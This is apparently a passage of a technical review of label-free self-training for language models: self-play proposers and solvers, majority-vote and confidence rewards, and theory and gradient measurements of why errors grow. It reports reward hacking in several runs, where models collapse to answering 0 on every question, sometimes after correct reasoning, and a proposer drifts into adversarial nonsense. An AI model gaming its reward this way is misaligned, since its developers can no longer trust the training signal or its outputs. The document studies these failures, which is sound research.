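The term $c$ in R-Zero's formula penalizes repetition. The program groups similarly worded questions in a batch, and $c$ is the share of the batch in the question's group. In Language Self-Play, $\bar R$ is the average score of the solver's responses and $\bar Q$ is an average quality rating, explained below.

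These rewards favour different tasks. If $p=0.1$, Absolute Zero gives the proposer 0.9, close to the maximum, while R-Zero gives at most 0.2. Absolute Zero gets its answer key by running a program, so it can favour tasks that the solver nearly always fails. In a vote among ten answers, $p=0.1$ means that all ten differ, so the "majority" answer is arbitrary.

R-Zero's reward is highest at $p=\tfrac12$. Huang, Yu and colleagues justify this with a bound from earlier theoretical work. The KL divergence between the current solver and an optimal one, which they use as a measure of how much the solver can still learn, is at least

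$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of regularization. The numerator is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and it is largest at one half. The argument treats $p$ as the chance of being right, but in R-Zero $p$ only measures agreement. The discount question, where five of ten rollouts agree on the wrong answer of 96, has $p=0.5$ and earns the full reward of 1 before the repetition penalty. The question with four correct rollouts and six scattered errors earns 0.8. R-Zero therefore pays its proposer more for the question with the wrong key.

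### What the four methods achieved

R-Zero makes two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately. The proposer trains for five steps against a frozen solver, then writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps the questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps. Huang, Yu and colleagues ran this cycle three times for their main results. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 48.6% to 53.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base. With questions from an untrained proposer, the two models reached 45.0% and 52.1%. About a third of the smaller model's gain and two thirds of the larger one's therefore came without training the proposer.

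The trained proposer wrote harder questions. A fixed solver correctly answered 59% of the questions from the first round but only 47% of those from the third. The pseudo-labels that served as answer keys also became less accurate. Using GPT-4o's answers as the truth, Huang, Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the pseudo-labels were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. In a fourth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy fell sharply.

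The decline came sooner when one model played both roles. In a separate check judged by Gemini, the share of correct answer keys fell from 63.4% to 32.6% over three rounds with a single model, and from 71.0% to 48.8% with two. The single model's benchmark accuracy peaked after the first round. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself because of its internal biases. But wrong keys alone don't explain when accuracy falls. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. The researchers suggest that loss of diversity and amplification of the model's own biases may also contribute.

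In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer begins with a single prompt that names a topic. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on 100 problems with linear equations. A coding version of the model went from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the point in each run with the highest test accuracy. A comparison run that rewarded only correct formatting reached 55.3% on the linear equations, so most of that improvement didn't depend on the vote. On multiplication, the same comparison reached only 82.6%.

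A sample problem from Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues shows how a harmless habit, giving whole-number answers, can become an error as the tasks change. The proposer began with sums such as 563 + 247 − 189. By step 20, it had written 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, kept only the 3 and answered 235. The researchers do not report how the vote on this problem went, but if most responses also dropped the decimals, training would have rewarded them for it.

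Absolute Zero avoids wrong answer keys of this kind. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Python runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same result, and later checks the solver's answer. As in SeRL, the proposer sees earlier tasks as examples, but it is instructed to write something different from them.

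Zhao, Wu and colleagues supplied only one seed program, which returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model then improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. It beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points on the combined average. These results strongly support using external rewards, since the training used no human-written mathematics problems. But running the programs in Python would not reveal whether a proposer kept writing the same narrow kind of program.

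Language Self-Play uses a single model as both proposer and solver and extends the approach to general requests. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's responses score badly. This reward alone sometimes led to adversarial nonsense, so Kuba and colleagues added a quality rating, $\bar Q$, which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to the request and response together on a seven-point scale. The main score comes from a separate reward model trained on preference data. The method needs no training prompts, but it is not strictly label-free, because other people's preference judgements can influence the reward through that model.

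Kuba and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by self-play and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of the original model, allowing ties. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons, against 40.9% for a model trained by GRPO on an existing set of prompts. The original model would win a third of comparisons against itself. When self-play followed the GRPO training, the win rate rose to 43.1%, but performance on one set of everyday chatbot requests got worse. They think this was probably because the proposer wrote requests in a structured style. If so, the form of the generated tasks changed what the model was good at, even though nobody had put that form into a seed set.

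### What "zero data" leaves in place

Several of these papers describe their methods as using zero data or no data, meaning that the loop needs no collection of training problems. The researchers still write a prompt, which determines much of what the proposer produces. Huang, Yu and colleagues told R-Zero's proposer that it was an expert setter of competition problems, listed branches of mathematics, and asked for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues had to revise their prompts by hand, and they acknowledge that even a little of this work could introduce bias. For programming tasks, they showed the proposer randomly generated numbers in the right format but no example problem, to avoid steering its choice.

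A proposer with a short prompt and no examples will write the kinds of problems that its earlier training made probable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that different starting models improved by different amounts with the same loop and seed program. In mathematics, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B went from 27.5% to 38.4%. The coding version started lower, at 23.9%, but finished higher, at 39.1%. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%.

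Removing the seed set can remove one source of bias but make the remaining sources harder to inspect. Researchers can read 500 seed problems and replace those that share an unwanted pattern, but to learn what kinds of problems a model tends to write, they have to sample many of them and know which patterns to look for.

### Later methods

Over longer runs, rewarding the proposer only for how the solver performs can degrade the quality of the problems it generates. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found this when applying self-play to theorem proving. To address it, the paper adds a guide, a frozen model that scores the problems.

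Another response is to bring back real questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but adds human-written examples to the proposer's prompt. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) selects real programming questions that the model still fails to solve after ordinary training. For each one, the proposer writes an easier variant and then a harder version of that variant, so that training gradually approaches the original. This improved pass@20 on LiveCodeBench by 2.5% over self-play without such targets. Human examples help guide the proposer, but they also allow patterns in the seed data to influence the generated tasks again.

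Two ambitious methods from 2026 use documents in place of example questions. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a proposer uses Wikipedia articles to write open-ended tasks, such as planning and long-form questions. The solver doesn't see the article and has to search for information. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the article, writes a marking scheme and grades the responses. The proposer's difficulty reward is $1-2\lvert \bar g-\tfrac12\rvert$, where $\bar g$ is the average grade. This is R-Zero's formula with grades in place of agreement.

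Average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Training the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts instead gave 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0. Without checks on the tasks, the proposer wrote generic ones that had little to do with the article. Judges of this kind also tend to prefer longer responses, and without a length penalty the solver's answers kept getting longer. A preference for a particular tone or viewpoint would be harder to notice than a preference for length, which is easy to detect and penalize.

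Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have the model write whole training environments: programs in which it takes several actions, sees the results and receives a reward. The proposer draws on documents from a large pretraining corpus and a memory of earlier environments. It also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\bar R_{\text{with hint}}-\bar R_{\text{without hint}}$$

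where $\bar R$ is the solver's average reward. An impossible task earns nothing because the hint doesn't help, and a trivial task earns nothing because the solver doesn't need the hint. This is a better test of whether a task can be learned from than agreement among answers. It is still open to error, because the proposer writes the code that checks the answer as well as the hint. If the code and the hint contain the same mistake, the gap can be large and the reward high.

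A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average than the strongest fixed-environment alternative across eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. On ACEBench-Agent, which tests the use of software tools, the advantage was 13.9 points. *LongZero* (2026) applies the same zero-data approach to reasoning over long texts.

### Model sizes and commercial use

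The models in these experiments have 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, and most have 3 billion to 8 billion. All are existing, openly available models, so the experiments don't show whether developers use such loops to train the models they release. Companies are at least studying the loops. The R-Zero team includes researchers at Tencent, and most of the Language Self-Play team works at Meta. Companies also have a financial motive. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, and a model that writes its own could replace some of these.

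The behavior of much larger models is hard to predict from these results. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. But R-Zero helped its 8-billion-parameter Qwen model less than its 4-billion-parameter one. Huang, Yu and colleagues tested models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters and found that larger models improved for longer, but accuracy eventually fell at every size.

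## What theory and gradient measurements say about which errors grow

Any method that trains on majority votes rewards some wrong answers, yet accuracy usually rises for a while before it falls. Two theories explain this differently. He and colleagues analyse one question at a time and conclude that training makes the model's most common answer nearly certain, whether or not it is right. Wilson and colleagues analyse a whole batch of questions and conclude that the effects of wrong votes largely cancel out, as long as they don't push the model in a common direction. A bias in the seed data could break that condition because it affects many questions at once.

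### How one question settles on one answer

He and colleagues start from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty. For one question $x$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Suppose training could find the exact maximum. At that point, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ must have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

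$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every response that ends in the majority answer and 1 for all the others. Let $p$ be the majority answer's share, meaning the total probability of the responses that end in it. Its odds at the optimum are then

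$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In this example, $\beta=1$ and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40. If the new policy serves as the reference for the next round, each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.72. The last column shows a rival answer that starts at 0.30.

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Share of the majority answer | Share of the rival |
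|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The calculation does not use the correct answer, so accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the majority is right and falls from 30% to 3% if the rival is right.

A theorem by He and colleagues extends this to training in which each update goes only part of the way to the optimum. It assumes a *stable majority*, meaning that the vote picks the same answer at every step as at the first, and *effective learning*, meaning that this answer's share rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the share converges geometrically to 1 at the rate $\rho=e^{-1/\beta}$, so the share left for all other answers eventually shrinks by the factor $\rho$ at each step. The final model gives only the initial majority answer, though it may still reach that answer by different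 chains of reasoning, in the same proportions as before training.

The argument supports the destination better than it supports the rate. In the proof, He and colleagues write each update as covering a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance to the optimum. Once the majority share $p_k$ is close to 1, this gives

$$1-p_{k+1}\approx\Big[1-\eta_k\big(1-e^{-1/\beta}\big)\Big](1-p_k)$$

If every update reaches the optimum, $\eta_k=1$ and the bracket equals $e^{-1/\beta}$, the rate stated in the theorem. With $\beta=1$, each step then removes 63% of the probability remaining on the other answers. An update that goes only 5% of the way to the optimum removes about 3%. The proof notes that the rate requires updates that reach the optimum, but the theorem's statement omits this condition.

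Effective learning is also too weak an assumption as stated. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, then to 0.475, with each gain half the previous one, rises at every step but never passes 0.50. The proof uses the stronger condition that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance.

GRPO may not meet that stronger condition. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO without a KL penalty. When the reward is 1 or 0 and free of errors, the probability of the unrewarded responses after a long time $t$ is about $4/(\eta^2t^2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Doubling the training time cuts this probability to a quarter, which is much slower than geometric convergence. The paper's reward marks correct responses, but the same equation should apply to whatever answer a stable vote keeps rewarding.

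The slowdown comes from the way GRPO scales its rewards. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that as the majority grows, the advantage of a response that agrees with it falls towards zero, while the penalty for a dissenting response grows without limit. When 90% of responses agree, an agreeing response has an advantage of +0.33 and a dissenting one has −3. But dissenting responses also become rare, so the net push on the log-odds shrinks in Rad and colleagues' model. It is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls from 0.50 at an even split to 0.30 at a share of 90% and 0.10 at 99%.

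There is some direct evidence of where training ends up. He and colleagues trained separately on four problems from MATH-500, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The initial majority answer's share of the rollouts rose from 7%–15% at the first step to 98.5%–99.8% after 50 steps, and the vote never changed. The drift towards near-certainty is clear, although the test covered only four problems and used far more rollouts than the researchers' default of eight.

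### What the KL penalty can prevent

The calculation above penalizes distance from the current policy, which changes every round. Standard GRPO penalizes distance from a reference model that stays fixed, at least for a time. If the reference is fixed and the majority stays the same, the optimum is the same in every round, so the share in the example would stop at 0.64 instead of climbing to 0.93 and beyond.

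A fixed reference therefore limits how far an error can grow, but in practice the limit is usually too loose to help. With rewards of 0 and 1, $\beta$ must be at least about 0.38 to keep an answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 from passing 0.90. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, at which the optimum multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The default runs by He and colleagues had no penalty, and adding one with $\beta=0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

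They also argue that most other intrinsic rewards have the same effect, because any reward that ranks a more probable response above a less probable one will widen the gap between their probabilities. If the reward is the response's own probability, it grows along with the gap. This argument is a sketch rather than a full proof, and it doesn't cover self-certainty, which can give a less probable response the higher score.

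### When the first majority loses

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already reached a similar result, that the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up exploiting the reward. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence to a single answer, assuming that each update reaches its optimum. The proof uses the average result of many votes, which removes the randomness of individual votes. In training, a vote among eight rollouts can easily go to the second most probable answer, and that changes the probabilities for the next vote.

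Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, treat this as a race between the two leading answers. If every answer had its own adjustable score, so that changing one score left the others alone, the runner-up would win with a probability of roughly

$$\Pr\!\left(Y>\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, $\eta$ is the effective step size, and $\bar\sigma$ summarizes the noise in the votes. Larger steps give the runner-up a better chance of winning, because a few lucky votes move the model further. In one simulated example with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

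In a real network, even the answers to a single question share parameters, so lowering the probability of a minor answer can also lower that of whichever leading answer is more closely linked to it. Hwang and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, using only the letter of the answer. The simple formula predicted the winners badly, even when a model trained on one question at a time. A simulation that included the measured links between answers did much better. Its predictions, fixed before training, identified the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

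When the model trained on 64 questions together, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing between questions. The researchers deliberately included many close races, so 68% is not an estimate for ordinary training. The experiments also used no KL penalty or written reasoning, and they adjusted only small add-on matrices rather than the whole model.

So the assumption of a stable majority often fails when two answers start close together. Once an answer dominates, though, it seems to stay dominant. In the sets that continued for 300 steps, the leading answer never changed on any of the 1,792 questions after it had reached 95%. A change of leader can replace a wrong answer with the right one or the right answer with a wrong one, because the reward doesn't depend on which is correct.

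### A batch of questions

The fall from 83% to 68% comes from an influence that the single-question theorem leaves out. Wilson and colleagues make that influence the centre of their theory. Training adds up the gradients of many questions and then changes the shared parameters once. If $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of response $y_{ij}$ to question $x_i$, the update from $B$ questions points in the direction

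$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i,\qquad g_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$$

When the vote is right, it gives the same rewards as the gold label and so the same $g_i$. The batch updates $G_{\mathrm{mv}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{gold}}$ therefore differ only because of the questions with wrong votes.

A wrong vote has little effect on its own question. For two Qwen3 models trained in batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question. For a Llama model with batches of 64, it accounted for 0.83%. Almost all of the change came from the other questions in the batch. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions on which the vote was wrong but at least one rollout was right. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update would still raise the true expected reward on 82% of them.

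They split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\mathrm{mv}}=(1-b)\,G_{\mathrm{gold}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\lVert E_\perp\rVert}{\lVert G_{\mathrm{gold}}\rVert}$$

The number $b$ is the *shrinkage*, and $R_\perp$ is the *misdirection*. With $b=0.2$ and $R_\perp=0.3$, the model moves 80% as far in the gold direction as it would with gold labels, and also moves sideways by 30% of that distance. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is worse because it teaches the model something the gold labels would not have.

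Proposition 2 of the paper gives the size of the misdirection:

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the $B$ questions with a wrong vote.
- $s_g$ is the typical length of one question's gold gradient, and $s_e$ is the typical length of the sideways error from one wrong vote.
- $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the gold gradients of two different questions. It is 0 if they have no direction in common and 1 if they are identical.
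- $\rho_e$ is the same average for the sideways errors.

The formula follows from how vectors add. The length of their sum grows with the square root of their number if their directions are unrelated, but eventually grows in proportion to their number if they tend even slightly toward a common direction.

Suppose 30% of 256 questions have wrong votes, each error is as long as a gold gradient, and the gold alignment is 0.022. The 256 gold gradients then add up to about 41 times the length of one. If the roughly 77 errors are independent, they add up to 8.8 times that length, and the misdirection is 8.8/41, about 0.21. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045, they add up to 18.4 times that length, and the misdirection is about 0.45. The next table varies the batch size.

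| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, independent errors | Misdirection, error alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.43 |

Larger batches average out independent errors but barely reduce shared ones. The illustration combines figures from two models, so it isn't a measurement of either. The gold alignment of 0.022 comes from Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions where the vote was right. The 0.045 is typical of shared errors that Wilson and colleagues created in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the gold alignment was only 0.0079. Using 0.0079 instead of 0.022, the misdirection in very large batches would be about 0.72.

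### Measured gradients in five models

Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of every response, then weighted the same gradients by each of the two rewards to see which kind of error majority votes make. They used three Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

A direct comparison of the updates would be hard to interpret, because even two gold updates differ when they come from different questions. The researchers therefore divided the questions into two halves and measured the cosine between the update from one half and the update from the other. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means directions at right angles. Let $X$ be the cosine between a majority-vote update and a gold update, $Y$ the cosine between two gold updates, and $Z$ the cosine between two majority-vote updates. The corrected cosine is

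$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $X$ was 0.834, $Y$ was 0.842 and $Z$ was 0.831, which gives a corrected cosine of 0.997. Across the five models, the corrected cosine ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and every 95% interval included 1. (Estimates can exceed 1 even though the true cosine can't.) This is strong evidence that, on average, votes and gold labels pushed these models in nearly the same direction. For some models, though, the intervals allow a sizable difference in direction. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct goes down to 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees.

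The errors also looked independent. In Qwen3-4B-Base, errors from questions with wrong votes had an average alignment of 0.0002, no higher than for a purely random reward, compared with 0.0066 for the gold gradients on the same questions. Sums of errors grew with the square root of the batch size, as expected if the errors have no common direction.

In the most informative test, the researchers corrupted the gold labels by reversing a given share of the rewards, either at random or by a consistent rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows the corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

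| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly reversing rewards left the direction of the update intact at rates up to 30%, although at 30% the update was too noisy for a confidence interval. Reversals also shrink the update. If each reward has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ of its full size, or 40% when $\varepsilon=0.3$. Rad and colleagues' model gives the same number. In it, learning depends on the probability of rewarding a correct response minus the probability of rewarding an incorrect one, here $0.7-0.3=0.4$. In their programming experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose when this difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

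The common rule did far more damage at the same error rate. Its cosine was negative, which requires a shrinkage above 1, so the reversed rewards must have outweighed the gold component. Shared errors are not always this harmful. A separately trained reward model had a higher error alignment (0.054) than the rule-based reversals, yet its corrected cosine was 0.982. The harm from an error depends on its size and on whether it opposes the gold component, as well as on whether it is shared.

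Confidence rewards do worse than votes by this measure, because they favour one kind of response on every question. Intuitor's self-certainty reward had a corrected cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 with the gold update on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models, after the researchers adjusted for response length.

The main comparison leaves out questions on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, since gold labels produce no update there. This makes majority voting look a little better than it is, because when every rollout is wrong, the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. The excluded questions are also likely to include those on which the model firmly holds a wrong belief. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the exclusion removed 92 of 256 questions. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256, the corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, but the misdirection in the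 batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

### Why gold labels still win

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with rewards from votes and once with rewards from gold labels. The results differed more than they should if the two rewards push in the same direction. After 20 steps, pass@1 on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and by 26.2 with gold labels. Maj@64 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels, a much wider gap.

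Training on votes corrected some wrong majorities on questions outside the training set. The starting model's vote was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, and after 20 steps the majority was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected by chance. Of the 68 problems where the vote started out correct, 3 became wrong. A theory that treats each question in isolation can't explain the corrections, because the model never trained on these problems.

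The remaining gap has no full explanation yet. Noise within each batch is an unlikely cause, because doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly narrow the gap. A more likely cause is that errors add up from one step to the next. The errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, far below the 0.400 for gold gradients but well above the 0.001 for a random reward. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than independent ones would.

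The timing of the vote also matters. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the model's responses using the untrained model's votes. These were almost as accurate as the current votes (right on 33% of questions, against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold component of the update, compared with 98% for the current votes.

The training evidence covers one model and no more than 26 steps, without a KL penalty. The model belongs to the Qwen family, whose members sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The gradient measurements are broader, but each was taken at a single moment, mostly before training, so they can't rule out that a small shared error grows later.

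### Errors that many questions share

A mathematical model of such growth comes from Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. It has $N$ questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. The model's log-odds of giving A to question $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, $v$ is a tendency that all questions share, such as a preference for one answer, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

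$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

$F(z_i)$ is the push from question $i$ towards its own majority answer, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term is He and colleagues' sharpening, slowed by a factor of $N$ because each question gets only a fraction of the training. The second term isn't slowed, because every question contributes to the shared tendency.

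If half the questions lean towards A and half towards B, their pushes on $v$ cancel. If random noise then tilts the model slightly towards A, undecided questions leaning towards A push harder and those leaning towards B push less, so the tilt grows. With votes among three responses, this happens while the probability of A is between 21% and 79%. When questions are more settled than that, their pushes counteract the tilt.

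The outcome depends on whether the questions settle faster than the tilt grows. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, which gives the tilt more time to grow. Above a critical number of questions, the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them, and the majority-vote reward approaches 1. In one set of simulations with $\lambda=0.1$, the critical number was about 540, and doubling $\lambda$ reduced it by a factor of four to five. This would explain why He and colleagues' small training sets were stable and their larger ones were not.

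Ding also tested the idea on a small network that had to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Training never collapsed when the network's design removed the shared tendency, but nearly every run collapsed when Ding added a strong one back. This experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than measurements on large models can, though the task is tiny. Forecasts made from the untrained network ranked the runs well by risk but greatly underestimated how often they collapsed.

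As a simple remedy, Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. The network no longer gave one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because a different shared pattern, unrelated to the task, took over.

These results make the two theories compatible. Sharpening describes what happens when a question supplies most of its own training, as when a model practises one problem for 50 steps. In a large and varied batch, the model's answer to a question changes mainly through training on the other questions, so an error specific to that question does little harm and may even be corrected. If many questions share an error, the batch reinforces it, much as repeated training on a single question reinforces a wrong majority answer.

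A bias common to the seed data is probably an error of this second kind. This is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues measured gradients on a varied collection of existing mathematics problems, not on questions that a model had written from a biased seed set. They do expect gold labels to have the greatest advantage where many questions involve the same misconception. With the discount error, for example, each wrong vote would reward the same faulty step, so the gradients should partly point in the same direction.

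A loop that writes its own questions could make this worse by raising the share of questions with the error. In the earlier example of a model that mildly prefers shop problems, the share of shop problems grew from 20% to 60%. If the vote were wrong on every shop problem, misdirection would rise from about 0.31 to about 0.85, using the same alignments and batch size of 256 as above. Experiments that plant a known belief in the starting data can test whether anything like this happens.

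Comparing votes with gold labels also misses any error that the gold labels would not have avoided. Both kinds of label could equally strengthen a habit of giving whole-number answers that fits every seed problem, or a political leaning that has no bearing on the answers. The two updates would then have a cosine of 1 even though both increased the bias.

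## Training runs on fixed sets of questions

A gradient measurement describes one update. To see what hundreds of updates do, researchers train a model on a fixed set of questions, compute the reward without the correct answers, and track the model's accuracy. People supply the questions, so the results don't depend on questions the model would write itself. Accuracy usually rises at first, often about as fast as it does with gold labels. In many runs it then falls while the reward keeps rising.

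### The rise and the fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They compared majority-vote rewards with rewards based on gold labels. Early in training, the two did about equally well on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, and majority vote sometimes did slightly better. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising, but benchmark accuracy and the share of rewards that matched the gold label both fell.

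That share falls because training removes the variety among wrong answers that had kept the reward accurate. Once all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, all eight rewards are wrong.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the decline. When the program split each batch into many small updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps, because the later updates used rewards computed from an outdated policy. Using more rollouts per problem also made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer completed one pass through the problems, about 270 steps, without collapsing. Extra rollouts make the vote more reliable by identifying the model's most common answer more consistently, but each update then strengthens that answer more reliably too. Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse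 to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Accuracy can also fall abruptly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes, using 16 problems per step. The model's best accuracy on other competitions was about the same as with gold labels when it trained on MATH's 12,000 training problems or on 919 older AIME problems. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen every problem once. That peak was about three quarters of the accuracy that gold labels eventually gave. Accuracy then dropped, just as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. Training on the MATH problems for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

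After the collapse, the model produced what looked like random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A model that always answers 0 earns the maximum reward because its answers to each question all match, and this behaviour may be easier to learn than solving hard problems.

Rahman and colleagues found a stranger version in Qwen2.5-3B, which they had trained on science questions. At step 846, on a question about the amount of sucrose needed to make a solution of a given concentration, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed, so each received the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a model that reasoned correctly under majority voting and then answered 0. These models could still solve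 the problems, but they had learned to give the same final answer to unrelated questions, much like the shared tendency in Ding's mathematical model.

### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

He and colleagues also trained the same model with five different intrinsic rewards, after tuning the settings for each.

| Reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |
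| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Sequence probability | Responses became shorter and shorter |
| Token-level entropy | Responses filled up with repetition |
| Sequence-level entropy | Responses filled up with repetition |

The last three failures occur because a model can raise its reward under those formulas by changing the length of its response or adding padding. A majority vote counts only the final answer, so neither change raises the reward.

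Self-certainty looked unusually robust here. Changing the number of rollouts or the size of the updates hardly affected it, although it also improved the model less. But Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty ended in collapse with every model and subject they tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their most stable model, collapsed after about 200 steps on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues had reported solid gains from the same reward. The reward formula alone evidently doesn't determine how long a run lasts before it collapses, and a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

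### One problem, thirty-two problems, thousands

To see what training does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, with sequence-level entropy as the reward and 100 passes over each problem. In 22 cases, training made the model surer of its most likely response without changing whether it was correct, which is the sharpening their theorem predicts. The most likely response went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

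The effect on other problems was different. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, trained a separate model on each, and tested each model on two problems it hadn't practised. In all six runs, both test answers went from wrong to right. This supports Wilson and colleagues' view that a wrong reward on one question can still improve the answer to another. But it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because the same two test problems had also gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so the model was already close to answering them correctly.

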